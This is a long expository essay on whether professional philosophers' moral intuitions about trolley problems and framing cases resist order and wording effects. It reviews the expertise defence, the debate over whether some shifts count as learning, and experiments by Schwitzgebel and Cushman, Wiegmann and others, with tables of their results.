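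Philosophers' verdicts on cases can be defended only if their first reactions are sound. Horvath stresses that philosophers' general expertise, which nobody disputes, does not imply that they are experts at judging cases intuitively. The evidence on where intuitions come from is compatible with a modest role for practice. De Cruz, in *Where Philosophical Intuitions Come From*, argues that many of them originate in spontaneous processes that develop early in life and also serve other purposes, but that they have a practised component.

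### Philosophy without intuitions

Herman Cappelen, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions* (2012), and Max Deutsch, in *The Myth of the Intuitive* (2015), argue that philosophers do not use intuitions as evidence. They base this on close readings of famous thought experiments, including those in a 1963 paper by Edmund Gettier. If they are right, experiments on intuitions do not test the evidence philosophers rely on, whether or not the participants are experts.

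Gettier argued against the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his cases, Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is justified and true. Gettier denies that it is knowledge. He writes that Brown is there "by the sheerest coincidence", and Horvath, who defends Cappelen and Deutsch, reads this remark as a reason for the verdict, namely that a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge.

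Weinberg, by contrast, thinks that philosophers cite a verdict as evidence and that their colleagues may challenge it but do not usually ask for an argument to support it. Horvath admits that nobody knows how often philosophers proceed in each way. He names Frances Kamm as a moral philosopher who openly relies on intuitions. The trolley literature contains other examples, such as Thomson's appeal to her "fairly sharp" intuitions about the driver and the surgeon. The denial therefore seems less plausible for this part of ethics than for Gettier's paper.

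Arguments also need premises. A philosopher might argue that it is wrong to push the man because it is wrong to use a person merely as a means. If they accept that premise because it explains why Push seems wrong and Switch does not, their argument depends on two verdicts that order can change. If they accept it on other grounds, such as a general theory of what people owe each other, a change in their verdict on Switch need not affect it. So Cappelen and Deutsch avoid the problem only where premises have support from outside the affected cases. Horvath replies that critics have not shown that such chains of argument end in intuitions, and that experimenters have hardly tested intuitions about general principles. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it does not show that the premises are reliable.

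Arguments may also fail to change verdicts. Horvath reports an experiment by Tomasz Wysocki (2017) on a case in which someone forms a true belief about the time by looking at a stopped clock. Neither an argument that the person knows the time nor an argument that they do not had a significant effect on participants' judgments. Perhaps people reach the verdict first and look for reasons later, but one experiment on one case cannot show that philosophers work this way.

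### What the defence predicts

Horvath distinguishes two ways experts might have better intuitions. On the master model, their judgments are far better than other people's across their field. In chess, the standard example, an international master rated 2400 wins about 97 percent of games against a club player rated 1800 and loses less than 1 percent. Since there is no agreed way to score moral verdicts, Horvath proposes that mastery should at least produce a very large difference between philosophers' verdicts and other people's. On the immunity model, experts need not have better judgments overall, but irrelevant factors influence their judgments less.

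The defences lead to different predictions:

| What protects philosophers | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Mastery | Philosophers' verdicts differ greatly from other people's, even if order still has some effect |
| Immunity | Order and wording change philosophers' verdicts much less than other people's |
| Careful reading | Philosophers show smaller framing effects, but perhaps not smaller case order effects |
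| Skill in argument | Philosophers' first verdicts may shift, but the principles they accept do not depend on the order of the cases |
| Public debate | Individuals may shift, but the consensus after long debate does not |

The prediction that training makes philosophers immune to order and framing effects bears most directly on the sceptic's argument. If it is right, the order of the cases should change ethicists' approval of throwing the switch by much less than the 16 points that Lanteri and colleagues found, and philosophers who specialize in other subjects might fall in between. Horvath asks for a substantial advantage in a wide range of cases within the philosophers' own field, so one favourable result would not be enough. Experimenters have since made such comparisons, though Rini has criticized their design.

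If ethicists already knew the cases, a small shift in their answers would be ambiguous evidence that training protects moral judgment. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for twenty years may give the same answer in either order because they remember their opinion. They may have formed that opinion as a student, when the order of the cases in their textbook could have influenced it.

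## The view that some shifts are reasonable

Some philosophers and psychologists think a shift in judgment can be reasonable, whereas sceptics and defenders of expertise usually count it as a mistake and disagree about who makes it. Someone who judges Switch more harshly after Push may have learned something from Push, and people who choose differently under two wordings may have taken the wordings to mean different things.

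### Learning from the first case

Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, argue that "order effect" covers two things. In an updating effect, a person's verdict on one case changes because they have considered another. In a genuine ordering effect, people who have considered all the same cases end up with different verdicts because they considered them in different orders. Updating one's views is part of learning, so an updating effect alone is not a reason to distrust a judgment.

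Suppose someone approves of throwing the switch because they think one should always save the greater number. They then read about the surgeon who cuts up one healthy person to save five, and are appalled. They have found a counterexample to their principle, so they have less reason to approve of throwing the switch. Horne and Livengood describe an experiment that Horne ran with other colleagues on this kind of learning. Participants rated their agreement with a utilitarian principle, judged the surgeon's case, and then rated the principle again. Their agreement fell. The researchers hid the case among other dilemmas and labelled only the ends of the rating scale, so participants could not easily remember their first rating and adjust it.

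Most studies of case order ask for a verdict after each case, and the program that Wiegmann and colleagues used did not let participants change earlier ratings. Such studies compare people who judged Switch before thinking about Push with people who judged it afterwards, and these groups could give different answers even if everyone were perfectly rational. For example, someone might start with odds of 4 to 1 that it is permissible to throw the switch. Thinking through Switch triples the odds, and thinking through Push halves them. If Switch comes first, they answer at 12 to 1, or 92 percent confidence. If Push comes first, they answer at 4 × ½ × 3 = 6 to 1, or 86 percent. But the person who began with Switch also reaches 6 to 1 after thinking through Push, and would then lower their earlier answer if asked.

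This kind of learning can explain why verdicts given along the way differ, but not why two orders would lead to different final verdicts. The same holds for conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence. Under this rule, after learning two facts, a person should be as confident in a claim as they previously were on the supposition that both facts were true. That supposition is the same whichever fact they learned first.

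Conditionalization assumes that people become certain of what they learn, which hardly describes reading about a trolley. Horne and Livengood also discuss Richard Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. If *p* is the claim that one may throw the switch, and *e* is the claim that saving more lives can justify killing, the rule is:

new confidence in *p* = (confidence in *p* given *e*) × (new confidence in *e*) + (confidence in *p* given not-*e*) × (new confidence in not-*e*)

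Order can matter under this rule. Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in *p* given *e* and 30 percent confident given not-*e*. Push leaves them 20 percent confident in *e*, and Switch leaves them 80 percent confident. If they finish with Push, their confidence in *p* is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. If they finish with Switch, it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78. The results differ only because the later case cancels the effect of the earlier one, which is a poor model of learning. The rule also doesn't fit the experiments, because on these numbers a person asked about Switch right after reading it would be 78 percent confident whether or not they had read Push first, whereas participants approve of Switch less after reading Push.

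To find out whether the order of the cases changes people's final views, experimenters must ask a question after both cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this by asking about the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Order affected philosophers' answers in their first study, but the effect did not reappear in their second. On this evidence, Horne and Livengood are right that genuine ordering effects have weak support. Learning still probably doesn't explain the effect of order on the philosophers' verdicts on Switch. Most of them already knew the trolley problem and could hardly learn anything new about Switch from a paragraph about Push, yet order affected their verdicts too.

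Order can be evidence. Horne and Livengood discuss the example of a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. If the scowl had come first, the child could reasonably have drawn a different conclusion about her mother's mood, because the order is part of what happened. In a trolley experiment, researchers usually assign the order at random, so it carries no information about the trolley.

Horne and Livengood also argue that if sensitivity to order were enough to discredit a judgment, people would have to distrust perception, memory, testimony and deliberation too. Their evidence includes order effects on estimates of duration, taste tests and jurors' verdicts. This is a good objection to the claim that any order effect makes a judgment unreliable, but the sceptic can rely instead on Demaree-Cotton's weaker premise, that a judgment is unreliable only if it is sufficiently likely to depend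 on the frame. People can also check an estimate of duration against a clock, but they have no comparable way to check a judgment about Switch.

Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that sweeping arguments against moral beliefs face a related dilemma. Either a factor such as framing is not a main basis for the belief, or it does not make the belief unjustified. Case order seems not to be a main basis for most people's verdicts, since they would approve of throwing the switch in either order. The dilemma does less to defend the minority whose verdict depended on the order.

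### Why Switch moves and Push does not

Whether a shift counts as learning depends partly on its cause. Any explanation has to account for why considering Push first lowers approval of Switch, while considering Switch first hardly changes approval of Push.

One explanation appeals to emotion. According to the dual-process theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene, Push provokes an immediate aversion, while Switch leads people to weigh the lives at stake. If Push comes first, the aversion lingers and makes Switch seem worse. If Switch comes first, the calculation is too weak to suppress the aversion to Push. If so, other upsetting stories should also lower approval of Switch. Wiegmann and Okan (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, gave some people a story about a brother and sister who have sex, and others a newspaper report about a couple who neglected their baby while raising a virtual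 child in an online game. Neither story changed ratings of Switch, whereas Push lowered them from 4.02 to 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 6. In another experiment, they changed Push so that pushing the man saved nobody. This version is presumably at least as upsetting, but it did not significantly lower ratings of Switch.

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple carry-over of emotion. Drop, which involves no physical force, provides weaker evidence. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, found that people rated Drop and Switch more similarly when Drop came first, although neither case's ratings changed significantly when considered separately. In a much larger sample, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that putting Drop first clearly raised the share of equivalence ratings. Drop is less upsetting than Push, but dropping a man to his death may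 still stir some emotion.

A second explanation is that people want their answers to be consistent. Having condemned one act that kills one person to save several, they feel they should condemn the next. On its own, this wish should make the verdicts on Push and Switch affect each other. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore suggested in 2012 that emotion strengthens the verdict on Push, so that it changes the weaker verdict on Switch but resists being changed by it. But Wiegmann and Okan found that Push lowered ratings of Switch just as much when people only read it and gave no verdict. So people need not be trying to match an answer they have already given, though they may have judged Push silently.

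Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014), in *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, explain the pattern by the causal structure of the cases. They compare Switch to an ambiguous drawing of a fork, which most people see as having four prongs unless they have just seen a similar drawing that clearly has three. In Switch, the rescue and the death are separate effects of one act, so a reader can see the act as mainly a rescue or mainly a killing. In Push, the death comes between the push and the rescue, so a reader cannot work out how the push saves the group without thinking about the death.

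Most people who read either case on its own see Switch as a rescue and Push as a killing. After reading Push, they can apply its focus on killing to Switch, because the act in Switch also leads directly to a death, but they cannot apply the focus on rescue in Switch to Push. Wiegmann and Waldmann predict a shift only if people can apply the focus of the first case to the second and normally evaluate the two cases very differently.

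To test this, they invented PosPush, in which someone pushes three people off the track to safety, and the vehicle then kills another person further along. The rescue comes before the death, so a reader cannot focus on the killing alone. Participants rated whether the agent should act, from 1 (certainly no) to 6 (certainly yes). In the last two rows of the table, the act saves 1,000 people instead of three.

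| Case | Paired with | Rating when read first | Rating when read second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Push | 4.40 | 3.51 |
| Push | Switch | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Switch | PosPush | 4.28 | 4.69 |
| PosPush | Push | 4.27 | 4.34 |
| Push | PosPush | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Switch, 1,000 saved | Push, 1,000 saved | 4.94 | 3.66 |
| Push, 1,000 saved | Switch, 1,000 saved | 3.08 | 3.37 |

Push and PosPush did not affect each other, although people judged them very differently. This counts against both the emotional explanation and a simple wish for consistency. The rise in Switch after PosPush is weaker evidence, since it was significant only on a one-sided test. The last two rows show a test of the idea that verdicts near the middle of the scale shift because people hold them less firmly. With 1,000 lives at stake, Push moved to the middle and Switch towards the top, so Push should have shifted instead of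 Switch. But Switch still fell, and Push did not change significantly.

Wiegmann and Waldmann found the same one-way pattern in stories about a burning house, a shark and poisonous fumes, even when the two cases came from different stories. They also asked people to rate the acts in Switch and Push from 1 (a clear case of killing) to 6 (a clear case of saving). Switch averaged 3.95 when it came first and 3.13 when it came after Push, while Push averaged about 2.5 in either order.

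Their explanation is the best supported of these, but it does not fit every result. The version of Push that saves nobody focuses attention on killing, and Switch allows that focus, so seeing this version first should have lowered ratings of Switch, but it did not. Wiegmann and Okan concluded that the first case must involve a trade-off of lives to have this effect. Mihailov and colleagues found another exception when they replaced the people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to break five cups, and someone can divert it towards one cup. In the other, someone can stop a toy truck by throwing a cup at it. These cases have the same causal structures as Switch and Push, yet when the researchers asked whether the agent should act, each case affected judgments of the other. People approved less of diverting the train after the throwing case, and more of throwing the cup after the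 diverting case. Mihailov and colleagues call this a puzzle and suggest that causal structure matters less when the victims are objects. A wish for consistency might explain it, since people have no strong convictions about teacups that would stop them from matching their previous answer.

### Does the cause justify the shift?

If Push leads people to notice that flipping the switch also kills someone, it works like a good analogy in an argument. Wiegmann and Waldmann give the example of an anti-piracy advertisement that begins with "You wouldn't steal a car" and ends by calling illegal downloads stealing. The advertisement gives no new facts about downloading, but a viewer may notice an aspect of it that they had neglected. Whether they should change their mind depends on whether the analogy is good.

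In Switch, though, readers are told that one person dies, whichever case they see first. On Wiegmann and Waldmann's account, focusing on one effect pushes the other into the background, so someone who now sees the killing more clearly may have stopped paying attention to the people saved. This change of emphasis counts as learning only if the new emphasis is better than the old one.

In the abstract of a talk also called *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann denies that such shifts have any normative justification, since what is right in one situation should not depend on which situation a person met before it. That is true, but meeting a counterexample can still change what a person has reason to believe is right. Wiegmann and colleagues report a more radical possibility, raised by an anonymous reviewer of an earlier paper. On theories such as Jesse Prinz's, emotion is part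 of a moral judgment, so if Push leaves a feeling that carries over to Switch, order might be morally relevant. They doubted that any philosopher would defend this, and the experiments with upsetting stories suggest that the feeling does not carry over.

### Wordings that may carry information

A similar defence applies to the disease problem, in which people tend to choose the safe programme when the text describes lives saved and the gamble when it describes deaths. The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400 will die". If so, the two descriptions are not equivalent. On average, the safe programme would be at least as good as the gamble under the first wording and at least as bad under the second, so it would be rational to prefer safety under the first and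 the gamble under the second.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave two replies. Their participants judged two such problems, one about a disease and one about a nuclear meltdown, with "saved" in one and "die" in the other. If people read the numbers as minimums, the wording should have had the same effect on both problems, but preferences in the second were closer to an even split. This reply is inconclusive, because someone who had just chosen the gamble might choose it again for consistency, however they read the numbers. The other reply is stronger. Experts on framing know that the numbers in such problems are meant to be exact, so if Mandel is right they should show a smaller effect, but philosophers who reported this expertise did not. Readers can test Mandel's explanation on themselves by replacing "200" with "exactly 200". If their preference still depends on the wording, that explanation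 cannot be the reason.

Words such as "saving" and "killing" might also convey what the agent intends. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, describe a case in which Carl can make a noise that draws a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated whether Carl should make the noise. Some read that it "will result in the five swimmers being saved", and others that it would result in the fisherman being killed. A commenter on their post suggested that the two wordings might imply different intentions, in which case the difference in verdicts might not be a mere bias.

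Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests that Carl wants to kill the fisherman, so anyone who attributes that intention to him has misread the case. Wiegmann argued that the intention would not matter anyway, because if Carl asked what he should do, it would be strange to answer that it depends on his intention. T. M. Scanlon and Frances Kamm defend similar views. Believers in the traditional Doctrine of the Double Effect could accept Horvath's reply but not Wiegmann's, since the Doctrine makes the permissibility of an act depend partly on what the agent intends.

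The commenter answered that the point holds even if intentions do not matter. Acts intended to kill are usually wrong, so people who react to the word "killing" are responding to something that usually goes with wrongness. Wiegmann agreed that this may be a good rule of thumb that gives biased answers in some cases. The habit may be reasonable, but it does not make both verdicts on Carl correct, because the two wordings describe the same act with the same results.

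### When a change of order adds information

One way to distinguish updating from a genuine ordering effect is to have two people read the same cases in opposite orders and let each revise all their verdicts afterward. If they then agree, the order affected only the timing of what each learned. If they still disagree and only the order can explain it, the order changed a verdict without adding information.

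A single reader can try a version of this by asking what reason the first case gave them, and whether it would count equally if they had read the cases in the opposite order. The surgeon's case passes this test. It is a counterexample to the principle that one should always save the greater number, and it gives a reader as much reason to reconsider Switch whether they read it before or after. Now suppose a reader disapproves of throwing the switch after reading Push, and explains that the person on the side track never agreed to die. If they would have approved of throwing the switch before reading Push, and would have seen no reason to change that verdict afterwards, then this reason did not produce their disapproval. The test can mislead, since people may defend their first answer out of pride, and two people can agree on a mistaken verdict. Still, it shows that to separate learning from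 bias, experiments would have to ask people for their verdict on Switch again after they read Push.

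## Are philosophers less affected than other people?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether training reduces the shift by comparing philosophers with other people who saw the same cases in the same orders, rather than by asking philosophers to judge Switch again after Push. In most such comparisons, including theirs, philosophers' judgments have shifted about as much as everyone else's.

### Three kinds of case

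Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, recruited participants online and grouped them by reported education: philosophers with a master's degree or doctorate in the subject, academics with an advanced degree in another field, and people without an advanced degree. They judged pairs of cases, and the order within each pair varied. Some pairs resembled Switch and Push. Others concerned moral luck, or whether the same conduct, such as drunk driving, deserves more blame when it happens to kill someone. The rest contrasted causing harm with failing to prevent it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person versus not offering one's own.

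Order affected all three groups to a similar degree. Among philosophers, 73 percent gave the two trolley cases the same score when the Push-type case came first, compared with 54 percent when the Switch-type case came first. The effect was no smaller among philosophy PhDs who reported ethics as an area of specialization or competence.

At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and counted those who said it was as endorsing the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62 percent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the Doctrine, compared with 46 percent of those who saw Push first. The gap grew when the researchers also took account of the moral luck cases, where one order encourages people to score both cases the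 same and the other encourages different scores.

| Philosophers compared | Endorsed the Doctrine after orders that favour different scores | Endorsed it after orders that favour equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| All, by order of the trolley cases | 62% | 46% |
| All, by order of the trolley and moral luck cases | 70% | 28% |
| Ethics PhDs, by order of the trolley and moral luck cases | 62% | 29% |

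A gap of 42 points is very large for such a well-known principle, especially since every participant had seen all the cases by then. The order of the trolley cases did not affect non-philosophers' answers in this way. Schwitzgebel suspects that many of them did not connect the abstract question with stories they had read much earlier. Philosophers did make the connection, and he thinks some chose the principle that fitted the verdicts that the order had already influenced. In his view, their training showed mainly as "skill in choosing principles to rationalize, post-hoc, scenario judgments".

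In a comment on Schwitzgebel's post, Jeremy Pierce objected that this turns a proper method into a fallacy, since some philosophers hold that we should look for the principles that underlie our judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel replied that people may reach a true principle this way, and may even defend it soundly. But if their support for it depends so much on an influence they would not accept as a reason, the principle probably did not guide their verdicts. Reflective equilibrium also lets people move from verdicts to principles, so the problem is the verdicts they started from.

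The results for principles were less regular than the headline figures. Order changed philosophers' answers about the Doctrine and about moral luck, but not about causing and allowing harm. Among the other participants, order changed only the answers about causing and allowing harm. The researchers had not predicted that the moral luck cases would affect answers about the Doctrine, and they later described this part of their evidence as tentative.

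### Do philosophers answer from memory?

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Rini objects that the philosophers and the other participants were doing different tasks. People new to the trolley problem had to form a judgment, while philosophers could report an opinion they already held, which the order of cases in a new questionnaire should not change. Rini would therefore expect no order effect among philosophers, whether or not training protects their intuitions, and she thinks the observed effect needs an explanation before anyone uses it against the expertise defence.

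Philosophers shifted despite their familiarity, which might seem to make the result worse for them. Rini replies that an unexpected result can also mean that something is wrong with the method. She mentions a brain-scanning experiment in which a dead fish seemed to respond to pictures of social situations. The experimenters ran it to show that inadequate statistics can produce such findings.

Rini considers four explanations. The first three are that some participants may have misreported their qualifications or never studied these cases, that some may have answered too carelessly to recognize the cases, and that others may have recognized them but never formed an opinion. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers, only 47.9 percent said outright that one should or should not throw the switch. The rest gave other answers, such as leaning towards one option or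 thinking that there is no fact of the matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman offered no undecided answer on the Doctrine, so people without a view had to pick a side. Rini argues that none of these three explanations threatens the expertise defence, which concerns the considered judgments philosophers build theories on.

The fourth explanation is that philosophers' opinions about these cases are unstable, so they form a new opinion each time they consider one. This is more serious, but Rini thinks it harms philosophy only if philosophers do not notice the instability. Someone who knows that their opinion about Push wavers can avoid relying on that opinion. Rini cites a 2010 experiment by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less effect on non-philosophers' verdicts when they were confident in them.

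*Comment on "How not to test for philosophical expertise"*, a published reply, objects that Rini offers no evidence for the empirical premises of her objection. This criticism is fair when applied to her premise that philosophers answer from memory. The premise is plausible for someone who has lectured on the trolley problem every year, but it is a claim about psychology, and the philosophers' answers count against it. Her explanations are still worth testing, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested several of them in their next experiment.

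### The 2015 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman emailed members of philosophy departments and comparison departments in the United States, leaving out those they had contacted for the earlier study. They analysed the answers of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, 94 percent of whom had a PhD, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant scored Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on the seven-point scale, where 7 is the worst score.

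Across all participants, the average rating for Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second. The midpoint, 4, means "neither good nor bad", so the average moved from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The averages for the other two cases moved less, and in the opposite direction. When these cases followed Switch, the average fell from 5.5 to 5.2 for Push and from 4.8 to 4.3 for Drop.

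Order also changed how many people gave both cases the same score:

| Participants | Cases | Equal scores, Switch first | Equal scores, Switch second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone | Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |
| Philosophy professors who specialize in ethics | Both pairs combined | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | Both pairs combined | 42% | 52% |

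If philosophical training protected people from order effects, the position of a case should have affected philosophers' judgments less than those of other academics. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between the two groups in how position affected the average score of any of the three cases, although their sample was large enough to detect a small difference.

The evidence on equal scores is less clear. A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that putting Switch second raised the share of equal scores by about 14 points among philosophers and about 27 points among the other academics. This difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), and the study could reliably detect only a larger one. Philosophers may have been somewhat less inclined to match their score for Switch to the score they had just given, but the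 order clearly affected them too.

Philosophers showed no sign of being less affected by framing in the disease problem and its nuclear counterpart. In whichever of the two problems they saw first, 79 percent of philosophers chose the gamble when the text described how many people would die, and 32 percent chose it when the text described how many would be saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. The gap was 47 points for philosophers and 40 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results count against the idea that careful reading protects philosophers from framing effects.

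Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite research in which philosophers did unusually well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short maths problems with tempting wrong answers. That reasoning skill apparently did not help them here. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also cite a study in which professional practice did not help intelligence analysts, who were more likely than college students to show a framing effect on the disease problem.

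### Fifteen seconds to reflect

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested whether philosophers would be less affected by order and framing if they thought harder. They told a randomly chosen half of the participants that they wanted reflective, considered answers. They asked this half to think of arguments for and against their initial view, and to consider how they would respond to variants of the case or to other ways of describing it. After reading each case, these participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before they could see the question, and could then take as long as they liked.

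The instructions made people slower, with a median time of 98 seconds on the first trolley case and 66 on the second, compared with 49 and 34 in the group without instructions. Reflection also affected the verdicts, since 39 percent of the reflective group gave the two cases the same score, compared with 54 percent of the others. But it did not reduce the effect of order or wording for either philosophers or other academics. The lack of improvement on the disease problem is especially informative because the instructions asked participants to consider other descriptions, which was the exact precaution they needed there.

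A minute and a half is very short by the standards of philosophical work, so this null result applies to a brief pause for thought. But it agrees with other research on reflection. Horvath cites experiments in which irrelevant factors influenced reflective people's verdicts as much as anyone else's. Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, recruited people through online platforms and a university and gave them a test of reflective reasoning and ten philosophical thought experiments. Reflective people tended to decide some of the thought experiments differently from less reflective people, but the order of the two tasks did not affect anyone's decisions.

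### Specialists and people with settled opinions

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked participants how well they had known the material. Among the philosophers, 77 percent had been familiar with trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40 percent said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment, and 20 percent regarded themselves as experts on them. For framing effects, the figures were 62, 26 and 13 percent. The effects of order or wording were no smaller in any of these groups than among the remaining philosophers.

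The expertise defence should work best for ethics specialists. Among them, the share of equal scores rose from 26 to 56 percent when Switch came second, compared with a rise from 42 to 52 percent among all other philosophers. This is not enough to conclude that specializing in ethics makes people more vulnerable, because the analysis included only 99 specialists, the difference between the two groups was not quite significant (p = 0.06), and it was one of eleven such comparisons. But the data give even less support to the claim that specializing makes people less vulnerable.

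The result surprised the researchers, who still doubted that Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, would rate Push and Switch as equivalent in one order but not in the other. Perhaps a handful of people who have published on these cases for decades are immune to order effects, but the experiment cannot show whether they are. Most philosophers who read and assess their work have less experience with the cases.

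These findings answer much of Rini's objection. The researchers sent invitations to addresses found on department websites, the long response times make it unlikely that most participants failed to recognize the cases, and order affected even the philosophers who reported prior knowledge and a stable opinion. Rini argues that the expertise defence is in danger only if philosophers' intuitions change over time, philosophers do not notice the change, and this happens to those who believe they have the relevant expertise. The experiment provides evidence for the last two conditions but no direct evidence for the first, because each philosopher answered once, in one order.

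Rini recommends asking the same philosophers again on a later occasion, and letting them answer "no settled view" and state their confidence in each verdict, as Wright did. Schwitzgebel and Cushman instead asked participants about the stability of their opinions in general, and only after they had scored the cases. A professor may be reluctant to call a professional opinion unstable in a questionnaire, yet still be cautious about relying on it in a paper. The experiment therefore may not have reached the judgments that philosophers use in their work.

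### The effect on the Doctrine did not replicate

In the 2015 experiment, the order of the trolley cases had no detectable effect on whether philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect. Of those who saw Switch first, 59 percent endorsed it, compared with 62 percent of those who saw Push or Drop first. In 2012 the figures were 62 and 46 percent, a much larger difference in the opposite direction. The confidence interval for the 2015 difference runs from 12 points higher among those who saw Push or Drop first to 6 points higher among those who saw Switch first. This excludes the 16-point effect found in 2012, at least under the new conditions.

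Those conditions differed in several ways. The disease problems came between the trolley cases and the question about the Doctrine, there were no moral luck cases, half the participants saw Drop instead of Push, and half were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers saw Push, received no such instructions and did not know of earlier research on how philosophers answer trolley problems. They are the closest match to the original sample. Among them, 22 of 40 supported the Doctrine in one order and 14 of 26 in the other. These shares are nearly the same, but the group is so small that an effect of 16 points remains possible.

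The claim that order changes philosophers' principles therefore depends on the 2012 study alone. The later data show a related effect of which cases people saw, rather than their order. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether helping several people by harming one is morally better, worse or the same if the harm is personal and face to face. Of the philosophers who had seen Drop, 32 percent said it was better, compared with 22 percent of those who had seen Push. The other academics showed no detectable difference. Philosophers may have fitted their principle to the verdicts they had just given. But Push involves harm at close quarters and Drop does not, so those who saw Push may also have learned something relevant from it.

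The other academics seem to have made a clearer mistake. Of those who saw Push, 60 percent endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect, compared with 50 percent of those who saw Drop, although the Doctrine treats the two cases alike. Perhaps they disliked the pushing and accepted a principle that seemed to explain their reaction. The gap was smaller for philosophers (63 versus 57 percent) and could be due to chance.

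### "You" or "Jim"

Researchers have tested philosophers for influences other than order. In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether people judge an act differently when they imagine doing it themselves than when they imagine someone else doing it. This difference, which psychologists call an actor-observer bias, is a framing effect because the facts of the case stay the same.

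Their first experiment used a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. A visitor to a small South American town finds soldiers about to execute twenty people. The captain offers to release the others if the visitor shoots one. The visitor was "you" in one version and "Jim" in the other, and participants said whether the visitor was morally obliged to shoot. The participants were 40 undergraduates at Rutgers University and 62 people with a philosophy PhD at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association. In a second experiment, 49 professional philosophers read Switch and said whether it was permissible to throw the switch. The researchers compared their answers with those that Thomas Nadelhoffer and Adam Feltz had collected from undergraduates in 2008.

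| Question | Participants | "Yes" when "you" act | "Yes" when another person acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor obliged to shoot? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Is the visitor obliged to shoot? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| May one throw the switch? | Undergraduates (2008) | 65% | 90% |
| May one throw the switch? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Both groups gave different answers to the two versions, but in opposite directions. The undergraduates were stricter about what they themselves were permitted or obliged to do, and the philosophers were more lenient. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers have different intuitions from other people, but not better ones. They considered whether the change of person might reflect a relevant difference. For instance, philosophers might believe that they would act from better motives than Jim. Anyone who defends philosophers on this ground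 would have to show both that many philosophers believe this and that they are right.

Later evidence suggests that there was little bias to explain. FORRT's *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, an entry in a database of replications, records that a large project on experimental philosophy failed to reproduce Nadelhoffer and Feltz's result in 2018. In a much larger sample, Horvath and Wiegmann later found the bias in neither philosophers nor laypeople. The original samples were small. If equal numbers of philosophers read each version of Williams's story, the 27-point gap represents a difference of about eight people.

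Horvath is just as sceptical of a follow-up in which Tobia, Gretchen Chapman and Stich reported that the smell of disinfectant influenced philosophers' moral judgments, because experiments of that type have generally proved unreliable. The case against the expertise defence is stronger without these two findings.

### Adding more options

The philosopher Peter Unger suggested another way to change people's verdicts on cases like Push. *When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) explains and tests his argument. In one version of the case, a trolley is rolling towards six people, and the only way to save them is to use a remote control to send a heavy man on roller skates into its path. Unger expected most people to think that one should do nothing. He then added two other ways to save the six, one that kills three people and one that kills two. He predicted that people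 given all four options would prefer sending the skater, which kills only one, to doing nothing.

The extra options change nothing about the skater or the six, so they should not affect whether sending him is better than doing nothing. If people's preference between these two options reverses when the others are added, at least one of their reactions is mistaken. Unger, who was arguing that only consequences matter, blamed the reaction to the version with two options. But his argument does not show which reaction is mistaken, because a list of worse options could also distract people from what is wrong with using the skater.

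Unger's wording was a poor test because 83 percent of Wiegmann and Meyer's participants would send the skater even when there were only two options. Their second experiment described a train heading for nine railway workers. One version offered a choice between pushing a heavy man off a bridge and doing nothing. Another added four other ways to stop or divert the train, each of which would kill between two and five people. Among participants who chose either to push or to do nothing, 75 percent chose to push when there were six options, compared with 56 percent when there were two.

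That comparison is weaker than it looks. Of all participants, 52 percent chose to push the man in the version with six options, slightly fewer than in the version with two. The difference in the comparison comes from the people who did nothing. Some of them may have preferred to divert the train, without changing their minds about pushing.

A third experiment, with 169 participants after exclusions, provides better evidence. When people judged Push by itself, 29 percent said that the man should be pushed. When they judged it after the version with six options, 74 percent did. That is a case order effect of 45 percentage points, whereas judgments of Push barely change when Switch comes first. People's verdict on Push therefore seems stable only when certain other cases come before it.

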